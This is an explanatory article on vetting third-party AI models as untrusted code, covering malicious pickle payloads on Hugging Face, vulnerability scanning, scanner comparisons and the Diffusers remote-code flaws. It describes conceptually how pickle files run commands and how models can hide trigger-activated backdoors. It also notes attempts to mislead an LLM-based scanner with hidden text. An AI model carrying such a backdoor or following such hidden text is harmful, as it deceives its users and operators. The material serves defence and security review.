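# Third-party AI models as untrusted code: vendor security review and vulnerability scanning

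## What an organisation takes in when it adopts an outside model

A third-party AI model is a model that one organisation trains and another uses. Most organisations cannot afford to train a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, so they take one from outside. Some download an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can copy and run. Others pay for a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's servers, and use it over the internet. Most downloads come from model hubs, sites where people publish models for others to use. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, held over 2.1 million models when *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four others.

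Security teams increasingly treat outside models as untrusted code, meaning they assume the software could do harm until they have checked it, and they run it with limited access. This practice comes from ordinary software development, where companies have long built products on packages written by strangers and managed the risk by checking suppliers, scanning files and consulting databases of known flaws. A model can go through the same checks, but how much a team learns from them depends on which part of the model it is checking, because a "model" here is a bundle of quite different things.

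### The parts of a downloaded model

Suppose a small company that sells garden furniture online wants a chat model to answer customer email, and an employee finds a suitable open-weight model on Hugging Face. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* lists the next steps as installing the packages that the hub requires, importing the model, checking that it fits the company's data and hardware, testing it, and deploying it. The company therefore installs outside software before it imports the model. By the time the model sends its first reply, the company depends on at least eight things that it did not make.

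| Part | What it does | Data or code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Data in a safetensors file; a pickle file can also hold commands |
| Configuration | Gives the model's dimensions and names its design | Data that steers code |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens, the numbered pieces that the model processes | Data that steers code |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Code, in a text field |
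| Custom Python files (some models only) | Define a design that the loading library lacks | Code |
| Loading library and its dependencies | Build the model in memory from its files | Code |
| Serving software | Keeps the model running and answers requests over a network | Code |
| Gateway | Routes each request to a model | Code |

The company loads models with Transformers, a library maintained by Hugging Face, using a single command. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library downloads the weights and the configuration, uses the configuration to select a model class (the Python code that defines the calculation), builds a model with random weights, and then replaces those with the downloaded weights. The configuration is plain text and contains no instructions, but it determines which code runs.

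Digregorio and colleagues used that kind of steering to attack Keras, another machine-learning library. They wrote a configuration file that named `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function for running system commands, where Keras expected the name of a model layer. Keras imported the function and ran their command while loading the model, despite a "safe mode" its developers had added to prevent this. The developers fixed the vulnerability in version 3.9 by restricting imports to trusted modules.

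Nearly all of the download is weights. Safetensors, the format that Transformers prefers, stores them as plain numbers, while a file in the older pickle format can run commands as it loads. The weights also need model code to work, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that a weights-only file moves the question of trust to that code. Transformers includes the code for common designs. For unusual ones, the code comes from whoever uploaded the model, and Transformers runs it only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Hugging Face tells users to turn it on only for repositories that they trust and whose code they have read.

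A company that checks only a model's main weights file would miss changes in behaviour caused by the tokenizer or by an adapter, which is a small add-on set of weights. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a tokenizer can alter how dangerous strings break into tokens, and a malicious adapter can redirect a model even when its base weights are unchanged.

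The chat template is the part that newcomers are least likely to have heard of. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains the need for it with two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a base model but were trained with different markers to separate the speakers' turns. Either model would do drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template, which inserts the right ones, is a program in Jinja, a templating language with Python-like syntax, and is distributed with the tokenizer. This means a short program from the uploader runs on every customer email, and anyone who edits it can change what the model reads.

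Serving software and gateways can fail in the same ways as other network programs. The developers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, warn that its access key protects only addresses under four path prefixes, and that many other sensitive addresses on the same server need no key. A company that relies only on the key leaves those addresses open to anyone who can reach the server.

### What changes with a hosted model

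If the furniture company had bought access to a hosted model instead, it would send the text of each email to the vendor and get a reply back. It would receive no weights, configuration, tokenizer, template or serving software, and would install only a small library for sending requests and perhaps a gateway. This would save the company a good deal of work, since the vendor would have to load the files safely and patch the servers, but it would also leave the company with almost nothing to inspect.

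The buyer must then rely on the vendor's documents, contract terms and record of reporting incidents. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published jointly with agencies of seven other countries, covers both ways of adopting a model. For models supplied by a vendor, it recommends that buyers examine the vendor's security and data handling, require it to report incidents, and set out each party's responsibilities in the contract. Customer data matters more in this arrangement because every email leaves the company and may go to another country.

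### How companies handle an untrusted package

Jinja2, the package that runs the chat template, is an example of ordinary untrusted code. It came in as a dependency, a package that another program needs, so the company never chose it. Dependencies also have dependencies of their own.

A company handling an outside software package first identifies its exact name, its version and the registry that supplied it, such as jinja2 version 3.1.4 from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The company then looks for known problems with that version. It also confirms that the file matches the publisher's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) or carries a valid signature (cryptographic proof of who made it). Next it pins the version, recording the exact number so that every later installation fetches the same release. It runs the program with access only to the files,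 networks and passwords the program needs. The company has to keep watching for new reports of flaws, since someone may find one in a version that has been in use for years. When that happens, it replaces the package with a corrected release or with something else.

These steps conflict in one respect. Pinning a version keeps out harmful new releases, but it also keeps out fixes. A company that pins a version without watching for fixes stays exposed to the flaws already in it.

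### Vulnerabilities, malicious releases and backdoors

A vulnerability is a mistake by a developer that lets an attacker misuse the code. Other people can find it by reading the code or by giving the program odd inputs, and the developer can then correct it. Every user of the affected versions has the same vulnerability and can apply the same fix.

In a malicious release, an attacker takes control of a genuine package, often by stealing a maintainer's password, and deliberately publishes a version with harmful code. Researchers can discover the code by comparing the new version with the old one, or by noticing that a program has begun to contact an unfamiliar server. Moving to a clean version afterwards is not enough, because the harmful code may already have run and copied the company's passwords.

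Security engineers use "backdoor" to mean a hidden way into a program, but in a model it means hidden behaviour. Someone with control over the training or the weights has taught the model to act normally until a particular trigger appears. The furniture company's model might answer ten thousand emails correctly, then promise a full refund to anyone whose message contains a certain odd phrase. A reviewer can't find this behaviour by reading code, because no line of code contains it. NCSC-NZ warns that the complexity of models makes such changes hard to detect before testing. Even a test will probably miss the behaviour unless it includes the trigger or something close to it.

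### CVE numbers, advisory databases and dependency scanning

Companies learn about vulnerabilities through the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, an international, voluntary effort that gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities identifiers such as CVE-2025-27516. The program authorises several kinds of organisation, many of them suppliers of the affected products, to assign identifiers as numbering authorities. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, has another authority assign the identifier.

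The rules treat deliberate harm differently from mistakes. An authority must not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but it may count a genuine product that someone has modified to be malicious. It also must not decide whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, including AI. An authority may therefore assign a number to a tampered model but doesn't have to, so a malicious release may not have one.

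A CVE number identifies a flaw. Companies check whether the flaw affects them by using an advisory database, which ties each flaw to exact packages and versions. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* describes one that gathers records from many others into a common format. OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that older naming schemes made it hard to match a CVE to a package automatically, because their names and version numbers differed from those in the registries.

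OSV's *Jinja2 vulnerable to sandbox breakout through attr filter selecting format method* (2026), for example, covers CVE-2025-27516, a flaw in Jinja2's sandbox. The sandbox is a restricted mode for running untrusted templates, and the flaw let a template's author escape it and run any Python code. The record names the package and its registry. It marks the flaw as "introduced" at 0, meaning the very beginning, and "fixed" at 3.1.6, and lists 51 affected versions individually, from 2.0 to 3.1.5.

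Dependency scanning is the comparison of such records with a list of what a company has installed. The list can come from a lockfile, in which a project records its pinned versions, or from a bill of materials, an inventory of everything in a product. For each package the scanner fetches the records with the same name and registry and applies a simple test. A version *v* is affected if

*introduced* ≤ *v* < *fixed*.

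The company's version, 3.1.4, falls between 0 and 3.1.6, so the scanner reports it. The same test covers the serving software. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2297* (2026), one serious flaw affects vLLM from version 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists a Malicious Packages Repository among the databases that publish in this format, so a scanner can also flag a malicious release that never received a CVE number.

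Scanning is only as good as the vulnerability records it uses, and databases publish those records at different times. The US government's database published its entry for the Jinja2 flaw on 5 March 2025, as NVD's *CVE-2025-27516* (2025) shows, while the PyPI record quoted above gives 7 July 2026 as its publication date. Where possible, each record lists the other databases' identifiers as aliases, so a scanner can recognise that several entries describe the same flaw.

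A match also doesn't show whether the company is in danger. An attacker can exploit the Jinja2 flaw only by controlling a template's content. A web shop that writes all its own templates could reasonably delay the upgrade for a week, but the upgrade is urgent for the furniture company because it runs a template that came with a stranger's model.

This system does not currently cover the weights themselves. The sources that OpenSSF lists include registries such as PyPI and npm, several Linux distributions and the Linux kernel, but not Hugging Face. A scanner can check every package around the model but have no records to check for the model itself. The system is even less useful to a customer of a hosted model. Under the CVE rules, an authority should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires action from others, and a lesser flaw that a vendor repairs on its own servers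 may meet neither condition.

### The comparison with a software package

Many security teams start from the idea that a model should be handled like any third-party package. Apache Spark, a widely used system for processing large datasets, takes this approach in its guidance, *Spark ML Model Security*. The guidance treats loading a model as loading and executing code, so it makes users responsible for giving models "the same security assessment, validation, and operational controls as any third-party software". It recommends loading models only from verified sources, checking hashes or signatures, running models in isolation, restricting their access to files, networks and credentials, and keeping the surrounding libraries up to date.

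In their security policies, TensorFlow's and PyTorch's developers both describe models as programs and equate running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. PyTorch's developers add that publishers should distribute the weights and the Python code separately.

The premise that AI models are code is too broad if taken literally. Apache Spark's developers apply it to all modern machine-learning systems, but model formats differ a great deal. Digregorio and colleagues found that XGBoost, a library for simpler statistical models, has a format that saves no executable code, and that ONNX, a format for exchanging models between systems, restricts a model to a limited set of operations. Safetensors files belong in the same group. Some caution is still warranted, because the same researchers' attack on Keras worked through a text file that looked like data.

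The weights pose a more serious problem, because the recommended practices establish less than a buyer is likely to want to know. A matching hash proves only that the company has the file its publisher released. NCSC-NZ notes that such a check on a dataset cannot reveal changes made before publication, and the same reasoning applies to weights. Isolation keeps a malicious file from reaching the rest of the server, but customers still receive the model's replies, as intended.

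A company can pin a model to a specific version, as it can with other software dependencies. If it doesn't, the Transformers library downloads whatever is on the repository's main branch, so two downloads under the same name can differ. Hugging Face advises users of custom code to specify a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository.

Replacement carries over less well from software packages to models. *Software Dependencies 2.0 (2025)* treats models as a new class of dependency, whose probabilistic behaviour makes the familiar problems of versioning and compatibility harder. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases and found that a project's set of models changed in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about one in seven. Libraries changed three times as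 often. Developers mostly added models and seldom removed them, and some added a second model just to test the first. These projects are public code on GitHub, and a furniture company may behave differently. But if it follows the same pattern, its model will stay in service while the packages around it change, and no advisory database will prompt anyone to review the model again.

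## Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face and the scanners that look for them

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use the pickle format. Attackers put a command into the pickle file, and it runs on the user's computer when someone loads the model. Pickle files can run commands by design, so the attack doesn't depend on a software bug. Dependency scanning therefore doesn't help much, because there is no faulty version to match and no fixed version to install.

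### How loading a pickle file runs a command

A program that is training a model holds it in memory as Python objects, such as lists, tables of numbers and instances of a library's classes. Pickle is Python's built-in tool for saving objects to a file and rebuilding them later. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, uses pickle by default.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved Python objects. A small interpreter inside Python runs the instructions in order, using a stack (a pile of values that instructions add to or take from). When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the top value on the stack.

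Plain data needs only harmless instructions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* disassembles a file that stores a single sentence into five instructions, one of which puts the sentence on the stack. Rebuilding more complicated objects requires calling Python functions. If a library keeps a table of numbers in a separate file, for instance, rebuilding the table means calling the function that reads that file. Pickle therefore has instructions that import a function by name and an instruction named REDUCE that calls it. The interpreter doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding an object.

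Hugging Face demonstrates the danger with a harmless file. It starts with an ordinary sentence saved as a pickle and adds a few instructions in front. When a user loads the result, the interpreter does the following:

1. It imports `exec`, a standard Python function that runs any program supplied as text, and puts it on the stack.
2. It puts a piece of text on the stack. The text is a one-line program that prints a message.
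3. It reaches REDUCE, takes both items off the stack and calls `exec` with the text. The message appears on the screen.
4. It continues to the original instructions, rebuilds the sentence and returns it.

The example uses `exec` because a pickle file can only refer to functions by name and can't define new ones. `exec` lets the file include new code as text.

If the furniture company loaded a model altered in this way, the command would run before the model answered its first email. Testing the replies afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem, since the file could also contain a working model, just as the example still returns its sentence. The main difficulty in scanning pickle files is that many legitimate models also call functions, so the company can't reject every file that does.

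### The malicious models of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that it had found about 100 models on the hub with harmful payloads, the parts of malicious files that do the damage. Its researchers were scanning new uploads several times a day. Most of the harmful models were in PyTorch format, and Keras was the next most common.

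One malicious pickle file on Hugging Face, from a new user named baller423, opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. To see what the attacker wanted, JFrog's researchers set up an isolated decoy machine with fake passwords and connected it to the attacker's server. The attacker sent no commands before the connection closed a day later.

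The address in the file belonged to a South Korean research network. Another model soon appeared with the same payload and a similar name, and its uploader warned people in the description not to download it. JFrog took these as signs that the uploaders might be researchers, but objected that researchers shouldn't publish working attacks that connect to real addresses. Some users reported a dangerous payload in a third model, from the same account as the second, and Hugging Face blocked it.

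The figure of 100 is hard to interpret because it is unclear how many of the 100 came from criminals. JFrog's researchers say they counted only real, harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers and bug hunters showing that they could run code, for instance by opening the calculator. The uploader's intent matters less to someone who has loaded a working reverse shell, since it gives a stranger control of the computer either way.

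Hugging Face was already scanning pickle files at the time. It labelled suspicious ones "unsafe" but let people download them.

In early 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models that contained reverse shells and had no such label. Hugging Face's scanning tool, Picklescan, processed the files differently from the software that loads them, so it missed commands that the loader would run. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle such files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like trials of a technique, partly because they didn't imitate any popular model.

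Hugging Face fixed this gap, but a scanner that reads a file without loading it still has to predict what a different program will do with that file. Any difference in how the two programs interpret the file can hide an attack.

### How many models still use pickle

Pickle models are still common on Hugging Face, although safer formats have existed for years. Kellas and colleagues studied repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% contained pickle models in March 2025. People downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month. About 1.7 billion of these downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors versions, so many users may never have loaded a pickle file. But repositories with only pickle models had over 400 million downloads a month, and they included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

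Pickle is much less common in newer models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two studies used similar popularity thresholds, but Kellas and colleagues included older repositories, which probably explains most of the difference. Publishers are moving away from pickle, but users still download older models. Some new pickle models are popular too, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

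### Four defences

**Lists of forbidden functions.** A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them, extract the names of the functions the file imports, and look for dangerous ones such as `exec`. Hugging Face's import scan works this way and displays the imports beside each file. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, also uses such a list. This approach interferes little with legitimate models, but it detects an attack only if the list includes the function the attacker uses. Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that a complete list is impossible because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious files, and five of those nine used functions that weren't on its list.

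Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, rejects any import that isn't on an approved list. An approved function must not run code, read or change the attributes of objects, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of loading. Trail of Bits engineers drew up the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In their own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

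Other researchers reported far more false alarms. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, found that Fickling rejected 37.8% of harmless models, and Qin and colleagues reported 99.5%. The difference may reflect different settings. Qin and colleagues blame a default list that permits only a few basic Python types, whereas Trail of Bits was describing a special mode for machine-learning files. With the wrong settings, Fickling could reject nearly everything a buyer scans.

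A company can also use a restricted loader, which applies a list of permitted functions while the file is loading. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, replaces the normal pickle interpreter with one that can call only a small set of approved functions and stops with an error if the file calls anything else. This avoids the problem that ReversingLabs found, because the same program checks the instructions and carries them out. However, the weights-only loader has had vulnerabilities of its own.

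The loader's main drawback is that it rejects some benign models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them, about 15%, had at least one model the loader couldn't open. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

Some libraries turn the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. A user who follows Flair's instructions may not realise that the normal, unrestricted loader is running.

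**Safetensors.** The most thorough defence is to store weights in a format that can't call functions, such as safetensors. A safetensors file has a header that lists the shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Hugging Face says that Trail of Bits has audited the format. The PyTorch Foundation has hosted safetensors since April 2026 (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

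The safetensors format can't store a complete Python object, so a library that saves its models as custom objects has to change how it saves and loads them. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle files in place. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises them to delete the old files, because users might load one by accident. If a publisher updates the weights in the pickle file but forgets to update the safetensors file, users will get different results depending on which one they load.

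Kellas and colleagues found that major developers mostly release their language models in safe formats, but that people who adapt and republish them sometimes add a pickle file containing the training settings. The furniture company could easily download such a file along with a chat model. It doesn't need to load the file and should delete it.

The table compares the four defences. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan and the weights-only loader on the same set of files. The Fickling result comes from a slightly corrected version of that set.

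| Defence | What it stops | What it misses or breaks | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden functions (ModelScan) | Files that import a listed function | Misses dangerous functions that nobody has listed | Caught 75 of 84 malicious files; flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones |
| Permitted functions (Fickling) | Files that import anything not on the list | Flags honest models with unusual functions | Caught all 80 malicious files; flagged 96 of 254 harmless ones |
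| Restricted loader (PyTorch weights-only) | Calls to unlisted functions during loading | Refuses honest models that need those functions | Blocked all 84 malicious files; refused 95 of 252 harmless ones |
| Safetensors | All function calls from the weights file | Can't store complete Python objects | None, since the test files were all pickles |

### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

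The weights-only loader applies the same short list of allowed functions to models from every library. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which generates a separate list for each library. A benign Flair model, for example, should need only the functions that rebuild Flair objects, and these can be identified from Flair's source code.

PickleBall starts with the class of model that the user expects to load. It reads the class's definition in the library's source code, notes the types of object that the class contains, and repeats this for each type until it finds no new ones. This produces two lists, one of functions and classes that a file may import and a shorter one of those that it may call. Separate lists are useful because a model often needs to refer to a function or class without calling it. In the tests, a typical library's policy allowed around 800 to 1,000 imports but only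 about 61 calls.

The user then loads the model with PickleBall's version of the pickle interpreter, which enforces both lists. If the file imports something unlisted, the interpreter substitutes an empty stand-in object and raises an error only if the program later tries to use that object. This lets PickleBall load models that still contain training information not needed to run them, such as optimiser settings.

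The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Other researchers' scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two. PickleBall blocked all 84. It correctly loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), while the weights-only loader correctly loaded 157 (62.3%). Writing the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and using them slowed loading by a median of 1.75%.

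The share of models that PickleBall could load varied widely between libraries. It loaded all 76 models from Sentence Transformers, a popular library for comparing texts, but only 15 of the 51 from YOLOv11, which detects objects in images. Many YOLO models failed because they referred to the same code by inconsistent names. Companies that use YOLOv11 would probably turn PickleBall off, though those that use Sentence Transformers might never notice it.

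The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them, although they expect better analysis software to remove this step. They acknowledge that an attacker might be able to do harm by combining functions on the list, though they knew of no such attack. PickleBall controls only what happens when a pickle file runs, so it can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

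### The newer scanners

Three projects from 2026 try to reduce false alarms without missing more malicious files. They use quite different methods, and their results are harder to compare than they look.

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a machine-learning classifier that recognises malicious pickle files by the structure and content of their instructions. It needs no list of functions or analysis of each library. On 727 files the researchers collected from Hugging Face (648 benign and 79 malicious), the classifier achieved an F1 score of 90.01%, while four existing scanners scored between 7.23% and 62.75%.

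The F1 score combines both kinds of error in one number:

*F1* = 2 × *caught* / (2 × *caught* + *false alarms* + *missed*)

On PickleBall's test files, SafePickle scored 81.22% and PickleBall 76.09%, but SafePickle isn't necessarily the safer choice. PickleBall missed no malicious files, so its entire shortfall came from false alarms. SafePickle's combined score doesn't show whether it missed any. A missed file is the more serious error for a company, because it could let an attacker steal every password on the server, while a false alarm might take an employee an hour to check. SafePickle also scored about nine points lower on PickleBall's files than on its own researchers' collection, which suggests that it is less reliable on files unlike those it was trained on.

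Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner designed to determine what a function does in a particular file. Their main example is `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object. An attacker can use it to fetch something dangerous, but YOLO models use it to rebuild an ordinary component. ModelScan, Picklescan and Fickling all flagged a harmless YOLO model that used it.

DITTO calls the same loading function that a user would call, so it finds the same pickle instructions. It intercepts them before they run and steps through them in a simulated interpreter. Whenever an instruction would import, call or alter something risky, DITTO records the attempt and continues with a placeholder for the result. It then discards the routine steps and gives the remaining steps to a large language model, which judges whether they look like part of rebuilding a model. Discarding the routine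 steps cut the text by 89% on average. When they were left in, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

The researchers tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. It caught all 92 malicious models and, averaged over three runs, wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. Picklescan also caught every malicious file it could scan, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.9% of the benign models, missed 8.4% of the malicious ones, and failed to scan about a fifth of the collection. DITTO took about 4.2 seconds per model, while the others took around 0.2 seconds.

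DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. When the researchers replaced the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all of them obvious demonstrations such as commands that print a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms the researchers examined, the language model's output correctly explained why the file was harmless but still labeled it malicious. An attacker might also try to manipulate the language model with text hidden in the file. DITTO passed a small test of this, but the researchers don't rule out that a more sophisticated attempt could succeed.

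Digregorio and colleagues (2026) instead run the model and watch what it does to the computer. Normal behaviour is easier to list for models than for software in general, because models are more alike than, say, a text editor and a web browser, which have good reasons to do very different things. Loading almost any PyTorch model involves reading certain files and reserving memory, and shouldn't involve starting another program or contacting a server.

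Their tool, RE-MOAT, loads a model in an isolated container and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system. It compares these with a list of 4 to 21 actions expected for that library and stage of use. The researchers wrote the lists after observing about 1,600 harmless models, and checked each entry by hand. Because RE-MOAT looks at effects, the file's format and the way the attacker hid the command don't matter. It detected all 31 demonstration attacks that the researchers tried, including some on Keras files and some that act only when the model makes a prediction.

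The researchers also ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious, with payloads that included reverse shells. Nobody inspected the files that RE-MOAT passed, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. The researchers had also excluded nearly 11,000 files that needed extra packages, and they monitored only the loading stage.

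A tool of this kind can detect only what happens on the machine where it runs. The researchers excluded three malicious files from another test because the payloads worked only on Windows and RE-MOAT runs on Linux. Ordinary malware sometimes checks whether it is being monitored and, if so, does nothing malicious. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though the researchers know of no model that does it.

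### What counts as malicious

RE-MOAT missed 26.2% of the malicious models in PickleBall's test files under the original labels, but made no mistakes after Digregorio and colleagues relabelled them. The researchers reviewed the malicious files and judged 21 of them harmless, including 18 that only printed a message or did something similar. RE-MOAT let all 21 through, and these were its only misses under the original labels.

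Both views are defensible. Printing a message does no damage, but a model has no reason to use `exec` or a similar function to print one, and a security team would probably want to know that someone had tampered with the file. Before comparing scanners' error rates, a team should decide whether it wants to detect all tampered files or only those that do damage.

The malicious examples also overlap heavily. By Qin and colleagues' count, 83 of DITTO's 92 malicious files came from PickleBall's collection. RE-MOAT's comparison with other tools used the same collection, as did one of SafePickle's tests. The perfect detection rates in several papers therefore come from testing on roughly the same 80 files, many of which researchers probably made as demonstrations. These rates are weaker evidence that the tools would catch a determined attacker, who can run the public scanners on a file before uploading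 it.

### Whether scanning gives false comfort

Some critics worry that scanning makes people careless. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 practitioners without telling them that the study was about security, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that used scanners. The name "safe mode" had a similar effect, although the researchers had broken the Keras setting it refers to. When they showed participants code that loaded a Keras model, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 if safe mode was on, and the number worried about the file running code fell from 44 to 8.

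The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold more widely. Feeling somewhat safer on a hub with scanners is reasonable, because scanners do catch malicious files. But the survey measured only how people felt, so it can't show whether feeling safer led anyone to skip another precaution.

Stronger evidence shows that the labels themselves can mislead. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own attack files to test its scanners. Two were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face had promoted as secure. None of the scanners supported Skops, but the hub labelled both files "Safe". A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate. The hub also labelled some Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code, even though the code did nothing.

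False alarms are common partly because malicious files are so rare. RE-MOAT found 23 in 77,974, or about 3 in every 10,000. Suppose a company scanned 100,000 similar files with ModelScan, and it performed as it did in the test by Kellas and colleagues, catching 89.3% of malicious files and wrongly flagging 6.3% of harmless ones. About 30 files would be malicious, and the scanner would produce roughly

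30 × 0.893 ≈ 27 correct alarms

99,970 × 0.063 ≈ 6,300 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Even at DITTO's false alarm rate of 0.7%, there would be about 700 false alarms to 30 real ones. These figures are rough because the true number of malicious files could be higher, but they fit what Qin and colleagues saw on Hugging Face. Among the popular recent pickle files they studied, the hub had labelled 21 "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. A team that sees enough of these warnings will probably start ignoring them.

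The same calculation also supports scanning. About 3 of the roughly 93,700 files that passed would be malicious, so a clean result would reduce the chance that a file was malicious from about 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100,000. That is a large reduction for a check that takes a fraction of a second, though it would be smaller if attackers had tested their files on the scanner first. Hugging Face can also scan every upload once for millions of users, most of whom would never run a scanner themselves.

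Scanning gives false comfort mainly when a company loads a file with no other protection because the scan came back clean. Digregorio and colleagues recommend using scanners only as a first line of defence, and in their 2026 work they suggest combining them with restricted loaders and run-time analysis. A scanner can miss an unfamiliar function that a restricted loader would refuse to call. Restricted loaders also block some harmless models, and run-time analysis can help a team decide whether a blocked model is safe to use.

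For the furniture company, the simplest policy is to choose a model with safetensors weights and delete any pickle files that come with it. Plenty of chat models meet this condition, so the company would rarely need an exception. If it did need a model that existed only as a pickle file, it could try PyTorch's weights-only loader first. If the loader rejected the file, an engineer could scan it, find which function caused the rejection, and check whether the model's library needs that function. The engineer could then load the file once, on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data, and save the weights as safetensors so that the server handling customer email would never have to open the pickle file.

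## Custom model code and flawed loading libraries: the Diffusers vulnerabilities of 2026

Saving a model's weights as safetensors stops the weights file from running commands, but the same repository can contain Python files that run when someone loads the model. Loading libraries are supposed to run these files only with the user's permission. In 2026 researchers described several ways around that safeguard in two Hugging Face libraries, and none depended on the format of the weights.

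### Why some models need their own code

Researchers who invent a new model design, such as a new way of keeping track of word order, have to publish their code along with the weights, or every user would have to rewrite it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The model's repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration, and the paper's sample command for loading the model turns on `trust_remote_code`, the setting that lets a repository's own code run.

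The setting is all or nothing, so once a user turns it on, the repository's code can do anything the user can do on that computer, including reading passwords and sending them elsewhere.

Siddiq and colleagues looked for custom code on five platforms. They found it in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories (1.74%), 3.2% of OpenCSG's and 4.65% of ModelScope's. Every repository in two small collections, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, relied on it. Nearly two-thirds of the models with custom code on Hugging Face generate text, which is what the furniture company wants a model to do. The researchers identified these repositories by a tag or by file names, so some of the models may load without the extra code.

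The team then identified the Python files that could run during loading and checked them with three static analysis tools, which look for risky patterns in code without running it. Each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Many findings were minor. For one tool, Bandit, 78% were `assert` statements, which programmers use to check assumptions. Another, Semgrep, mostly found riskier practices, such as loading pickle files or running text as code. A search for known malware signatures matched 2,562 repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and the study found no clear evidence of attacks.

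The researchers also ran four scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses, including Picklescan and ModelScan. The scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly inspect model files. A clean scan result on the hub is therefore weak evidence that a repository's Python files are safe. Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning, and none of the five isolated custom code while it ran.

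That leaves the decision to the user, who may not understand it. Siddiq and colleagues read roughly 600 developer discussions and found that many people thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a version.

### What failed in Diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Developers install it about 200,000 times a day. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), published in July, describes three vulnerabilities that let a repository run its own code on a user's computer even with `trust_remote_code` off. Zaban and Shani, who work for the security company Zafran, reported two of them to Hugging Face on 19 March. Hugging Face fixed all three in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April.

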